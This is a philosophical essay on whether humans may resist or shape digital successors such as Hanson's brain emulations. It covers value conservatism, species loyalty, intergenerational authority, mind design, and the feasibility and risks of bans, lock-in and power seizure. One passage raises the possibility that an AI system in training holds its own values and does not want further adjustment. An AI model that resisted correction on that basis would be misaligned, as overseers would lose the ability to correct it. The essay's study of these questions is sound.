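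Cohen also described a man who replaces his defective flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial parts, and he called the scene "ghastly". An em would have no flesh left. Pugh and colleagues question whether the scene is so ghastly. Anyone who shares Cohen's reaction has a reason not to be scanned, but the reaction is poor evidence about what life would be like for someone who wanted to be.

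Critics suspect that Cohen was defending an ordinary bias towards the status quo. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to have more of something, such as intelligence, but not good to have less has to explain why the present amount is best. Cohen has an answer, because he never claimed that existing things are the best possible, just as the man with the violin doesn't think his grandfather chose the ideal instrument.

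A different objection is that Cohen's examples are convincing mainly because the things in them have a long history. Suppose Michelangelo had just finished the Eve and immediately thought of a better statue, which he could make only by destroying her. Pugh and colleagues think there would be much less reason to stop him, because nobody would have had centuries to admire the Eve. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who want to maximise value can explain many such cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. If history does add value, there is strong reason to protect human languages and cities now, but there would soon be strong reason to protect em cities too, because the residents of a typical em city would live through a thousand years of history in one calendar year.

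Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can justify replacing something valuable, though he thought people should still mourn the loss. People who accept the total view, on which trillions of modestly happy ems easily outweigh a few rich humans, will probably think the gain is large enough, but people who doubt that creating happy strangers can make up for losing what they love will disagree.

He also held that justice always overrides the conservative bias, which makes it hard to use his view to defend humans' position in an em world. In the version of Hanson's forecast that is comfortable for humans, they live like pensioners while most ems work for near-subsistence wages. Cohen thought that inequalities due to luck were unjust, and the humans would owe their comfort largely to having owned capital before the ems arrived. A follower of Cohen might therefore have to side with the ems against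 the humans. She could also object to creating such an economy, but her objection would then be that it is unjust to ems, which has little to do with attachment to humanity.

### Depending on those who come later

People who love a college or a language usually want it to outlast them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value now depends on others living on after they die. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile and no more children are born, though nobody dies early.

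Scheffler thinks many activities would seem pointless in these situations. A scientist might see no reason to work towards a cancer treatment that would take a century to perfect. Even activities with more immediate rewards, such as writing or scholarship, might lose much of their appeal. He concludes that, in some ways, people's ability to lead lives they value depends more on strangers being born in the future than on their own survival.

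Callard told Hanson on Minds Almost Meeting that the infertility story horrifies her more than the thought of her own death. But she worried that Scheffler's claim makes humanity a pyramid scheme. There will be a last generation. If its members' lives have no meaning because nobody follows them, then the generation before has been working for the sake of meaningless lives, and the same problem applies to every earlier generation, including ours.

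Hanson thought she was exaggerating. He compared the last generation to colonists on Mars who see an asteroid destroy the Earth. They would be very sad, but the loss might make them more serious about their own lives. He also suggested that people may want the human story to reach a certain length rather than last forever. If he is right, the living depend on their successors less than Scheffler thinks, though they still have a lot to lose.

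People attached to human practices might not be consoled by ems who had dropped them. Hanson finds comfort in much stranger successors, and said that if humanity died out, it would reassure him to know that aliens somewhere had lives they found valuable. Islanders about to die in a volcanic eruption might likewise be glad that people live on another island. But an islander who had spent her life collecting her people's songs might not find much comfort in neighbours who would never sing them.

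Different activities require successors to share different things with us. Ems would be excellent successors for a mathematician, since they could take up her unsolved problems and work on them a thousand times faster. A Welsh poet needs people who read Welsh, and a cancer researcher needs future patients, who would have to come from the remaining humans because ems have no cells that could become cancerous.

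Successors can also carry on a practice while giving up much of what it used to involve. Doctors no longer bleed their patients, but they continue the work of doctors who did, because both aim to cure people. Ems who gave up violins for instruments that suited faster minds could be continuing music in the same way. But if they stopped making music to save computing power, they would have ended the practice, however many recordings they kept.

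In the comfortable version of the em future, humans could keep up their practices. In Scheffler's stories humanity disappears, but here a village choir could go on singing beside an em city and recruit its members' grandchildren. The greater threat is to activities that people pursue to contribute something new. A human physicist would know that ems had probably settled her question long ago in their subjective time. She might still enjoy physics, as people enjoy running even though cars are faster, but she could no longer hope to advance it.

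This is a serious loss, and Scheffler helps explain why people would feel it even if the ems treated them well. But it doesn't follow that ems would owe it to anyone to take up human practices, just as a novelist's dependence on readers doesn't oblige anyone to read her.

### Siding with humans

Williams advised people not to fix the values of remote generations, but he was much more combative in *The Human Prejudice*, which defends giving human beings special consideration because they are human. He thought the universe has no point of view, so it is confused either to believe that humans matter to it or to worry that they matter to it very little. Humans do matter to humans, and someone who puts them first is claiming only that they are more important to her. She needn't think they are superior to anything.

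Peter Singer calls this attitude "speciesism" and regards it as a prejudice like racism. He thinks how serious it is to kill a creature depends on that individual's abilities, such as self-awareness and reasoning, whatever its species. By that test, a conscious em would matter as much as a human with the same mind.

Williams replied that people justify favoring humans differently from how they justify racism. When challenged, racists couldn't just say "he's black," so they made false, self-serving claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to need no such support. If people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking what those human beings can do.

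To show that loyalty to one's species is a real ethical idea, Williams imagines the arrival of benevolent aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group trying to avoid assimilation. People understand such a group's appeal to loyalty as an ethical one, even though they may disagree about whether the group is right to resist.

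Williams then supposes that these fair-minded aliens decide that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He thinks that philosophers who accept only moral principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with the aliens, and that if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their hesitation wasn't one more prejudice. At that point, he writes, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

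Singer answered that people ask this question in wartime to make doubters look like traitors, and that it distracts from asking what is right. He has a point, since the question would be just as stirring if the aliens were the ones under attack. But Williams asked it about a plan to remove everyone, and people don't need a theory of human superiority to defend themselves against that.

Julian Savulescu criticized the burning-building example, and *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) restates and extends his argument. If the humans in the building were permanently unconscious, people would feel much less need to send every available rescuer. If rescuers had to choose between one permanently unconscious human and a friendly alien with a mind like ours, they should save the alien. So people probably responded to the original example as they did because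 the victims were *persons*, meaning beings with capacities such as self-awareness.

Pugh and colleagues think that when a human person and an alien person are both trapped and rescuers can save only one, it may be permissible to choose the human out of loyalty, much as a man may save his brother before a stranger. But this preference is weak, and it applies only once people have given both the consideration they owe any person.

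In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against Savulescu and Singer. Savulescu complains, among other things, that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is. This complaint proves little by itself, because the family someone is born into is also arbitrary, and people still have reasons to favour their relatives. A mother can put her daughter first without believing that her daughter is better than other children.

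However, a landlord who says that he has nothing against black tenants and simply prefers his own people still wrongs the families he turns away. Loyalty doesn't imply superiority, but whether a particular act of loyalty is acceptable depends on what it does to outsiders. The mother may spend her savings on her daughter's education, for example, but she may not sabotage another child's exam.

It is also unclear that ems would be outsiders. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the best basis for loyalty to humanity is the long history humans share, in which they developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals. The first ems would share that history up to the day of the scan and would remember living through the last part of it, so someone loyal to humanity for this reason might think of them as relatives. Ems could also argue back. Williams observed that the only moral question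 people face about other animals is how to treat them, since animals can't ask for justifications or give them. He thought it would be a grave mistake to think of intelligent aliens this way, and it would be at least as bad to think this way of ems who spoke our languages and had read our books.

Williams noticed that critically minded people tend to dislike group loyalty in dominant groups and to sympathise with it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans are dominant today and could prevent ems from existing at all, but a few years into an em economy they would be a small minority asking to be left alone. Their loyalty would therefore seem easiest to sympathise with when it could no longer achieve much.

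### Protecting the old and preventing the new

The aliens in Williams's story want to manage humans, while the ems in Hanson's forecast would mostly ignore them. Hanson's forecast is closer to another possibility Williams mentions, in which two very different species agree not to attack each other and live apart. If humans and ems kept such an agreement, attachment would give humans good reasons to look after their own people, places and practices. Even in a world with ems, they could put forests and old cities into trusts, teach their languages to their children, and insist on secure property and control of their own towns.

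In another version of the Michelangelo story, he has enough of the unique material left to carve the Eve without touching the David. Someone who loves the David then has no reason to stop him. Cohen's bias is a reason against destroying a valuable thing to make room for a better one, but it doesn't apply to adding a new thing beside the old. Once ems existed, the same bias would protect them too, because they would be among the valuable things that exist.

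A defender of resistance could reply that the em world would destroy something valuable even if it left every human and building untouched, because humans would no longer govern themselves or shape the future.

Some parts of this loss matter more than others. When poor men and then women got the vote, landowners lost a position that their families had held for centuries. Many of them were sincerely attached to it, but that gave them no good reason to keep other people from voting, because what they were attached to was power over others. Humans who wanted to keep running their own affairs would have a much better claim than humans who wanted to keep running everyone's. In practice, it might be hard for humans to run their own affairs without some power over others. A town that controls its own schools, but can't stop the em city upstream from heating its river, has lost some control over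 its own affairs as well as status.

To justify preventing the em world, people attached to human ways of life would have to show that those ways of life couldn't survive alongside it. In Hanson's scenario, the em economy doubles every month, so it grows about four thousandfold in a year. If its use of land and energy grew as fast, ems who started with a thousandth of what was available would need all of it within ten months. Economies can grow without using more land, and Hanson expects ems to live in a few dense cities, so this calculation isn't a prediction. But it is a reason to worry that the two worlds might not coexist for long.

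Promises would also have to last much longer for ems than for humans. At typical em speeds, an agreement that protected a human village for thirty years would have to survive thirty thousand years of em politics. Hardly any human institution has lasted even one thousand. Hanson relies on shared property laws, which are a better safeguard than goodwill, but he has no example of laws that lasted thirty thousand years.

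If people could show that coexistence would fail, their case for resistance would rest mainly on the ordinary right not to be killed or dispossessed, which they have whether or not they love their way of life. Attachment would strengthen the case by explaining why compensation isn't enough. If a company offers villagers better houses elsewhere so it can demolish their village, they can reasonably refuse because they want to stay. People resisting digital descendants would still need to show that milder protections wouldn't work.

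They would also have to answer people whose attachments lead them to want ems. Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's view supports extending human lives, because this preserves something valuable that already exists. Consider a woman whose husband is dying, and who believes that an em of him would still be him. She wants to keep the husband she has, not to get a better one or a new kind of world. A ban on ems that protected her neighbours' way of life would, as she sees it, take away her only chance of keeping him.

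## Do the living have a right to decide what their successors will value?

Even excellent reasons for wanting a different future don't by themselves entitle people to bring it about. Whether people who dislike the em future may act on their reasons depends partly on how much authority the living have over their successors.

### The earth belongs to the living

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that nobody seemed ever to have asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought he could prove that it does not. He started from a principle he considered self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argued that if a man's debts could stay attached to his land after he died, he could use up in his lifetime what the land would yield for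 several generations, and the land would then belong to the dead.

To find out how long a debt could last, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one, so the next generation would start free of debt. Real generations overlap, so he set the limit at the point when most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead. He used a table of 23,994 deaths published by the naturalist Buffon to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that debts, laws and constitutions all expire after that. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, would be "an act of force, and not of right."

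Jefferson argued that a law that lapses by itself is safer than one that later people have to repeal if they dislike it, because unequal representation, factions and bribery often stop a majority from getting its way.

Madison answered in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A country that borrows to repel an invasion spares its descendants a conquest, and can fairly expect them to help repay the loan. He warned that if laws kept expiring, most property rights would expire too, and people might fight over the new rules. Madison also pointed out that majorities can bind minorities only if people tacitly accept majority rule, since nobody asks each new adult to agree to it. Jefferson's own calculation had relied on majorities, so it depended on tacit consent too. Madison still liked Jefferson's principle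 as a curb on unjust burdens, and would have been pleased to see the United States announce it.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), argued that constitutions enable later generations as well as constrain them. He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which limit what speakers may do but also make it possible for them to say anything. A country that had to decide every few years how to hold elections would have less time to decide other things. Some inherited values may be useful in the same way. For example, a child who learns from her parents to care about evidence and fairness can use those values to criticise them.

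Jefferson's nineteen-year limit would make little sense for ems, because at a thousand times human speed they would experience nineteen years in about a calendar week. Most ems at any moment would be short-lived spurs, and if most of these ended instead of retiring, his method would give the ems laws that lapsed within a day or so. But his principle doesn't depend on the number, and his worry about repeal is more serious for values than for laws. People who hate an inherited law know they hate it, but if their ancestors had made them love it, an expiry date wouldn't help, because they would pass the law again every time it lapsed.

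If each generation may manage the earth only for its own time, people today may decline to make ems while they live, but they have no right to forbid their grandchildren to make them. They would have just as much trouble justifying an em economy that their grandchildren couldn't undo.

### The power of one generation over the next

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis took a darker view of relations between generations in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others by means of nature. An aeroplane's owners decide whom it carries, and it can be used to bomb others. Contraception gives the living power over the unborn, since they can use it to decide who will exist and, through selective breeding, what those people will be like.

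Lewis then imagined a generation that could use breeding, conditioning and a perfected psychology to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, because those ancestors would already have decided how the machines would be used. Even within the dominant generation, a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would choose for billions.

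Teachers had always tried to mould the young, but with little success. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, and Lewis was grateful to the mothers, nurses and children who had ignored such plans. Earlier teachers also considered themselves bound by the morality they taught, which Lewis called the *Tao* and believed to be a body of objective moral truths recognised by cultures everywhere. He compared these teachers to old birds teaching young birds to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The Conditioners would have only their impulses to act on, because they couldn't be guided by a sense of duty while deciding what sense of duty people should have.

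In an essay on the book, Carlsmith takes this seriously because he thinks advances in AI could put people alive today in a similar position. Even if everyone on Earth voted on which values should guide the future, they would be very few compared with the people who had to live with the result. He also agrees that something would be lost if moral realism were true and the Conditioners didn't believe it. They might do terrible things, and even if they did the right things, they would be imposing their wishes on later people, whereas a moral realist could try to help those people see a truth that bound everyone.

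Carlsmith is much less impressed by Lewis's argument about what follows if moral realism is false. Showing that a world without objective morality would be frightening is no evidence that objective morality exists. Lewis's charge of tyranny would also apply to nearly everybody. Lewis describes a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If there are no moral truths, the father is choosing his son's values whether he calls such a death noble or foolish. Parents, friends and artists would all be tyrants on a small scale, so Carlsmith concludes that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad.

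Carlsmith also denies that the Conditioners would have nothing to guide them. If they could make later people love cruelty instead of joy, they could refuse because they love joy themselves and don't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that they can't rely on their love of joy when deciding whether to preserve it. Carlsmith replies that someone who could redefine the word "dog" to mean cats can still talk sensibly about dogs today. In the same way, a person can hold a value now even if they could change it later.

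Carlsmith's argument is stronger than Lewis's, but Lewis's concern about a few people ruling billions doesn't depend on what the few believe about morality, because a devout Conditioner could be as oppressive as a cynical one. As Carlsmith says, Christians don't have to endorse inquisitions, and people who are sure of the moral truth don't have to endorse forcing it into anyone's brain.

How much power the living have over their successors depends on whether the values they choose endure. Lewis himself noted that each generation limits its predecessors' power when it rebels against tradition. If values keep drifting, as Hanson expects, no generation will dominate all the others, and those who try to control their remote descendants will probably fail.

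### Designing a child

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that genetically designing a child's traits would damage the relationship between the child and the designer. He contrasted this with upbringing. If parents push their daughter towards music with lessons and praise, as a teenager she can argue with them, give up the piano or decide that she loves it for her own reasons. If they had altered her genes to make her musical, she would have nothing to argue with. Habermas feared that she might not be able to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her parents' equal. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would agree.

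A person can't argue with genes she received by chance either. Habermas answers that chance has no intentions, so someone who owes her temperament to it isn't living out somebody else's plan. Carlsmith doubts that this makes any difference to her freedom. He asks readers to suppose they learn that a powerful being created them because they would pursue exactly the goals they now have. They could still quit their jobs or join the circus, just as they could before. This seems right about freedom, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about equality. A woman who learned this might feel as free as ever and still resent the being for having had such power over her.

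In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults must hold some of a child's rights in trust until she can exercise them. A small child can't yet choose a career, a religion or a spouse, but adults can take those choices away before she is old enough to make them. Feinberg discussed a 1972 US Supreme Court decision that allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He worried about any education that prepares a child for only one way of life. But he accepted that no upbringing is neutral, because it helps form the self that will later choose. He thought parents should be guided by the child's own early inclinations and give her more say as she grows.

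Both arguments can apply to people who don't exist yet. Someone who buries a bomb with a twenty-year fuse under a school wrongs the children it kills, even if none of them was alive when he buried it. Similarly, if a company designed an em's mind so that it could never consider another way of life, the em would have a complaint as soon as it existed. The non-identity problem makes Feinberg's version of the complaint harder to state, because this em never had a more open future to lose. Feinberg's defenders would have to argue that the company wrongs the em in the way Kavka's couple wrong the child they have in order to sell. The problem is smaller for Habermas, because his concern is how two people stand towards each other once both exist.

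Neither argument implies that an em who is never made has a complaint, and neither counts against every way of making ems. A surgeon who agrees to a scan at forty has already chosen her work and argued with her parents, and her em would remember doing both. But scanning a small child and planning the rest of her upbringing around an employer's needs would be wrong by either philosopher's standard.

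### A boulder and two buttons

Hanson makes a harsher charge in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He writes that people who fear AI would allow only "aligned" AIs, by which they mean ones that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled."

Carlsmith tests such language with a thought experiment. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in firm moral rules. You haven't brainwashed anyone, because Sally never existed and Bill had no earlier values for you to override.

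In Carlsmith's essay on Lewis, you can create either Alice, who loves paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. Whoever you create will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. You create Bob, knowing that he will choose joy. Carlsmith insists that Bob is not a slave. Nobody has caged him or put a device in his brain that shocks him whenever he thinks about paperclips. He can deliberate as long as he likes, and he freely chooses joy because he loves it, just as you freely chose to create him.

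This is a good reply if mind control means overriding values someone already has. But Hanson can't object to all shaping of new minds, because in the same Quillette essay he welcomes people giving AIs a tendency to value laughter, friendship, law and democracy. He must be objecting to control that is total and permanent. In his 2012 comment on machine intelligence, he wrote that extreme brainwashing revolts people because it leaves children "so committed to certain teachings that they can no longer question them."

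The boulder case doesn't answer that objection. People could reasonably be disturbed if you had made Bill incapable of ever doubting his moral rules, even though you had changed nobody's mind. Carlsmith himself describes a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. This dictator still looks like a tyrant even though he brainwashes no one.

The case is also little help once a mind exists. Carlsmith points out that engineers train today's AI systems by repeatedly adjusting the same network, whereas Bill is created in one step. At some stage of training, the network might have values of its own and not want further changes. If it mattered morally, continuing to adjust it could be closer to breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain.

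The difference is easier to see with ems, because every em starts as a copy of somebody who already has values. Choosing to scan one willing volunteer instead of another is like diverting the boulder. Adjusting a working em's sense of reward so that it stops missing its friends is like breaking into Alice's house. Editing a scan before anyone runs it is harder to classify, because no running mind objects. But if a woman agreed only to be copied, and the edited em would wake up with her memories but without her love for her children, her objection should carry a lot of weight. The engineers are using her mind to make someone she would hate to become.

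Changing an existing mind by force may sometimes be justified. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. You have no bullets, only a dart that would permanently make him kind, a change he would never agree to. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, since you would be allowed to shoot him dead. But he thinks it would be wrong to fire it at a law-abiding woman who likes paperclips and stacks boxes of them in her garden. You may use the dart on the Nazi because he is about to commit murder, not merely because he has different values. By this standard, people might be allowed to alter ems who were about to kill them, if they had no gentler defence, but not ems who merely worked too hard.

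### Whether standing back is neutral

People who dislike all these kinds of control might decide to leave their successors' values alone. The blogger who reposted Hanson's comment replied that this is also a choice, and that if choosing a friendly AI over an unfriendly one counts as brainwashing, so does choosing the unfriendly one. The blogger added that choosing blindly makes no moral difference.

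Carlsmith argues similarly that people who stand back leave the future to others, who have no better claim to influence it, and to forces that have no aims. One such force is natural selection, which produced parasitic wasps and smallpox as well as human kindness. Carlsmith adds that people are part of nature, so their choices don't interrupt a natural course of events.

This shows that standing back needs a justification, but the justification may be easier to find. A surgeon who declines to operate also makes a choice, and her patient may die as a result, but she needs his consent only if she operates. Carlsmith admits that blind forces have one advantage over planners, since they can't dominate or oppress anyone.

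Leaving the em economy alone would not secure this advantage. Employers would choose which minds to copy, and perhaps how to raise them, in order to make a profit. An em could therefore find that others had shaped it for their own purposes, as Habermas feared. Yet no employer would intend the society that their combined decisions produced, so the ems would have designers, but nobody would be responsible for the society as a whole.

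Deliberate control on a larger scale has its own dangers. Hanson noted that ensuring that all artificial minds had approved values would require either that every team building them agree on those values or that the first team to succeed stop all the others. Anyone with that much power could impose a mistake on everyone, and perhaps make it permanent. Lewis doubted that anyone in history had abandoned traditional morality, gained power and then used it benevolently. Separate employers would make different mistakes, and people could compare the results. This would be less reassuring if competition pushed every employer towards the same mistake, such as breeding curiosity out of workers because it uses computing power.

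Some interventions would require much less power over successors. A law against disabling an em's ability to question its work would restrict employers, who would exist and could challenge the law in court. The law would still reflect present values, since someone has to think that questioning matters, but ems could reach their own conclusions about their work and reject those values, including the value of questioning.

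### How parents and schools do it

Parents influence their children's values every day, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. Carlsmith explains why they can't simply respect the values a child already has. A mother might wonder whether to teach her toddler to share, in case he is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would despise the lesson if he thought it through. But a toddler's values aren't that definite yet, so she can't get his permission without first helping to form the values he would base it on.

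People tolerate this partly because parents have little control. Hanson observes that parents have long tried to imprint their values on their children, "with modest success." Children have friends, read books their parents dislike and eventually leave home. Most parents also try to live by what they teach, so a child can see how the values work in practice and notice when her parents fall short. Schools can be more worrying, because a state can make attendance compulsory and choose what every pupil reads. But a good teacher can tell a class that democracy is valuable and also set an essay on the case against it.

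People who want the first ems to love leisure or nature could start by teaching children to value these things. The first ems would be copies of people who had grown up in human families and schools, so a child taught this way may later be copied. But employers would decide whom to copy, and they might pass over people who love leisure or nature.

Copying would also remove much of what protects children from ambitious parents. A father who wants obedient children may get one daughter who obeys him and another who argues with him. An employer who raised a hundred young ems and got one perfectly obedient worker could make a million copies of that one and stop running the rest.

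## What would prevention take, and are there better courses?

Even if the living are entitled to shape their successors in some ways, they may lack the power. Hanson thinks they would need worldwide control over reproduction to keep selection from determining future values. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), long before *The Age of Em*, he argued that fast, cheap copying could again make evolution a strong influence on human values. Minds that valued life even when it was hard or short would soon outnumber minds that insisted on comfort.

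A ban that covered most of the world wouldn't stop ems. Suppose that countries with 99 per cent of the world economy banned them and the rest allowed them. If the em economy doubled every month, as Hanson forecasts, the countries with ems would overtake all the others combined in about seven months. To prevent this, the others would have to enforce their ban abroad quickly, by embargo or war.

Milder limits have a similar weakness. According to Gizmodo, Hanson accepts that minimum wages could raise ems' pay but expects them to disadvantage the places that adopt them. The further the legal wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly employers would run hidden copies, and stopping this might take draconian enforcement.

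A world government could close these gaps, but selection would then favour whoever was best at winning the government's permission to reproduce. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson concludes that the only way to avoid such selection is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He doesn't think this is worth doing. He fears that a civilisation that froze itself in a changing universe would slowly rot, and that the freeze would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens.

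Bostrom, who feared that evolution among uploads might destroy everything people value, was more willing to consider such control. He argued that if evolution does tend toward that outcome, people can avoid it only by creating a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

Hanson and Bostrom both discuss how to control selection in general. Someone who objects only to ems could settle for banning that one technology. Societies have sometimes restrained a single technology, and a ban wouldn't require anyone to control how many children people have. Her values might still die out, since groups with higher birth rates could displace her group, but she would have prevented the lives she objected to.

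### Has any generation chosen its future?

In a series of short forum posts, the researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never controlled its own future. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, or that states, widespread slavery and stricter social hierarchies would follow, and nobody really chose the modern world either. Garfinkel thinks that as long as competition or random drift remains strong, no generation gets to choose. Some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence, but he thinks that over long periods technology and economics have changed societies more than drifting values have.

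If he is right, people who resist ems can't claim to be keeping control of the future, because they never had it. Garfinkel suggests clearer things to fear. Individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things for good. Ems as Hanson describes them would be fairly satisfied, so people who resist them would mainly have to fear lost influence or the missed chance. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance is bad only if the people who took it would have chosen a better future than the one that came without it.

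*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi 2023) examines whether humanity could get such a chance. Guive Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In an interview about the paper, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explained that by "chosen" he means chosen in advance. He expects the inhabitants of almost any future to find it reasonable, since many things work better when the people involved like them. So the em future could be evolutionary even if every em would vote to keep it.

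Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that are profitable but unwanted. Separate powers could agree to forbid them and keep to the agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors.

Someone who thinks an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these should think it at least as likely as all three failing. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government will form, a 70 per cent chance that coordination will fail if none does, and an 80 per cent chance that defence won't help if both are missing. She should then think an evolutionary future is at least 39 per cent likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He argues that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary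 future without being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

He also sees reasons for hope. For most of history nobody had the technology to govern the whole world, so past failures to choose are weak evidence about what people with better tools could do.

### Technologies that people have restrained

The most encouraging of Assadi's examples is the campaign against chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs without a world government to force them. Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The ozone layer could survive a few years of cheating, but ems whose economy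 doubled every month could take over the world in that time.

Manufacturers also had affordable substitutes for CFCs. The closest substitute for ems would probably be another kind of AI, which might bring much the same competition.

Nuclear power is a harder test because countries lose something by restricting it. Many restrict it more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and Assadi thinks they could become more competitive by relaxing the rules. Competition evidently doesn't force every country to adopt every useful technology. But a country that gives up nuclear power only has dirtier air or more expensive energy, while a country that gave up ems could go from rich to insignificant in a year or two if Hanson is right about growth.

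Governments with very different traditions have also adopted similar rules against human cloning. They give up little by keeping these rules, because a cloned baby would take about twenty years to grow up and would give its country no obvious advantage. By contrast, an em could start work the day after the scan.

Countries have found restraint much harder when it affected their military power. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but couldn't agree on terms with the Soviet Union. Garfinkel notes that the plan failed mostly because of politics, not the design of the technology.

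Judging by these cases, a worldwide ban on ems might work for a while if few groups could make them. Early scanning would need rare equipment, and inspectors could look for the power and cooling that large numbers of ems would use. The ban would be much harder to enforce once anyone with a stolen scan and an ordinary data centre could start an em workforce.

### The cost of so much power

An authority able to find every hidden em could find almost anything else. Caplan thinks the em future would be terrible, but he has also described a possible danger of preventing it. In an essay that Assadi quotes, he argues that a global totalitarian state could be very stable. It would have no foreign rivals to fall behind and no outside world where its rulers could see a better way of life. It could even stagnate on purpose, since "Avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow.

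Even a benevolent world government might preserve terrible mistakes. A slave-owning society with the power to prevent changes in values would have used it to preserve slavery. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argued that our society is probably doing something seriously wrong without knowing it. Most other societies have done so, and ours is unlikely to be an exception. There are also many ways to go wrong, such as being mistaken about who matters morally or what we owe them. If twenty of our practices each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being a moral disaster, the probability that at least one of them was a disaster would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20).

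Someone can want to prevent ems without wanting to make her own values permanent. She might favour a government that banned ems and left everything else open to debate. But its later rulers would inherit the means of enforcing the ban, and might use them for other purposes.

The extreme result would be *value lock-in*, in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it. Lukas Finnveden and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced AI could make this technically possible. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that the argument assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They think elections, individual rights and the separation of powers make one unlikely to arise in a liberal democracy. If they are right, a campaign against ems could make lock-in more likely, because a permanent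 worldwide ban would need an institution of roughly this kind.

But doing nothing could also make some choices permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might become fixed this century in ways that shape civilisation indefinitely.

Goldstein and Salib use invented numbers to explain why they wouldn't gamble on a good dictator. In their example, a small group with good morals that seizes power has a 20 per cent chance of producing a future half as good as the best possible one. Markets and democracy are certain to produce a future 45 per cent as good as the best. If failure achieves nothing, seizing power produces a future that is, on average, only 10 per cent as good as the best (0.2 × 0.5).

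The result depends heavily on the 45 per cent. The philosopher William MacAskill is much less optimistic in the opening essay of *Better Futures* (2025), a series from the research organisation Forethought. He thinks that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. With his number, the dictator looks slightly better. MacAskill doesn't draw this conclusion. *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in the series, recommends making it harder to seize power, for example by requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and by having several companies supply military AI. One reason to agree with him is that people who seize power usually believe they have good morals, so the 20 per cent may be too high.

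### A pause to settle values

MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which people who are already safe from extinction work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices such as settling other stars. In an interview that Felix Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally committed but still defended slavery. He thinks we are probably making mistakes just as serious. In *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

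Hanson objects that irreversible change can come from many small choices about work, family and technology, not only from a few dramatic decisions. Within decades, these choices may add up to something too hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People might also grow so used to a static world of debate that they came to think it ideal. The reflection might go on forever if any small group could veto ending it.

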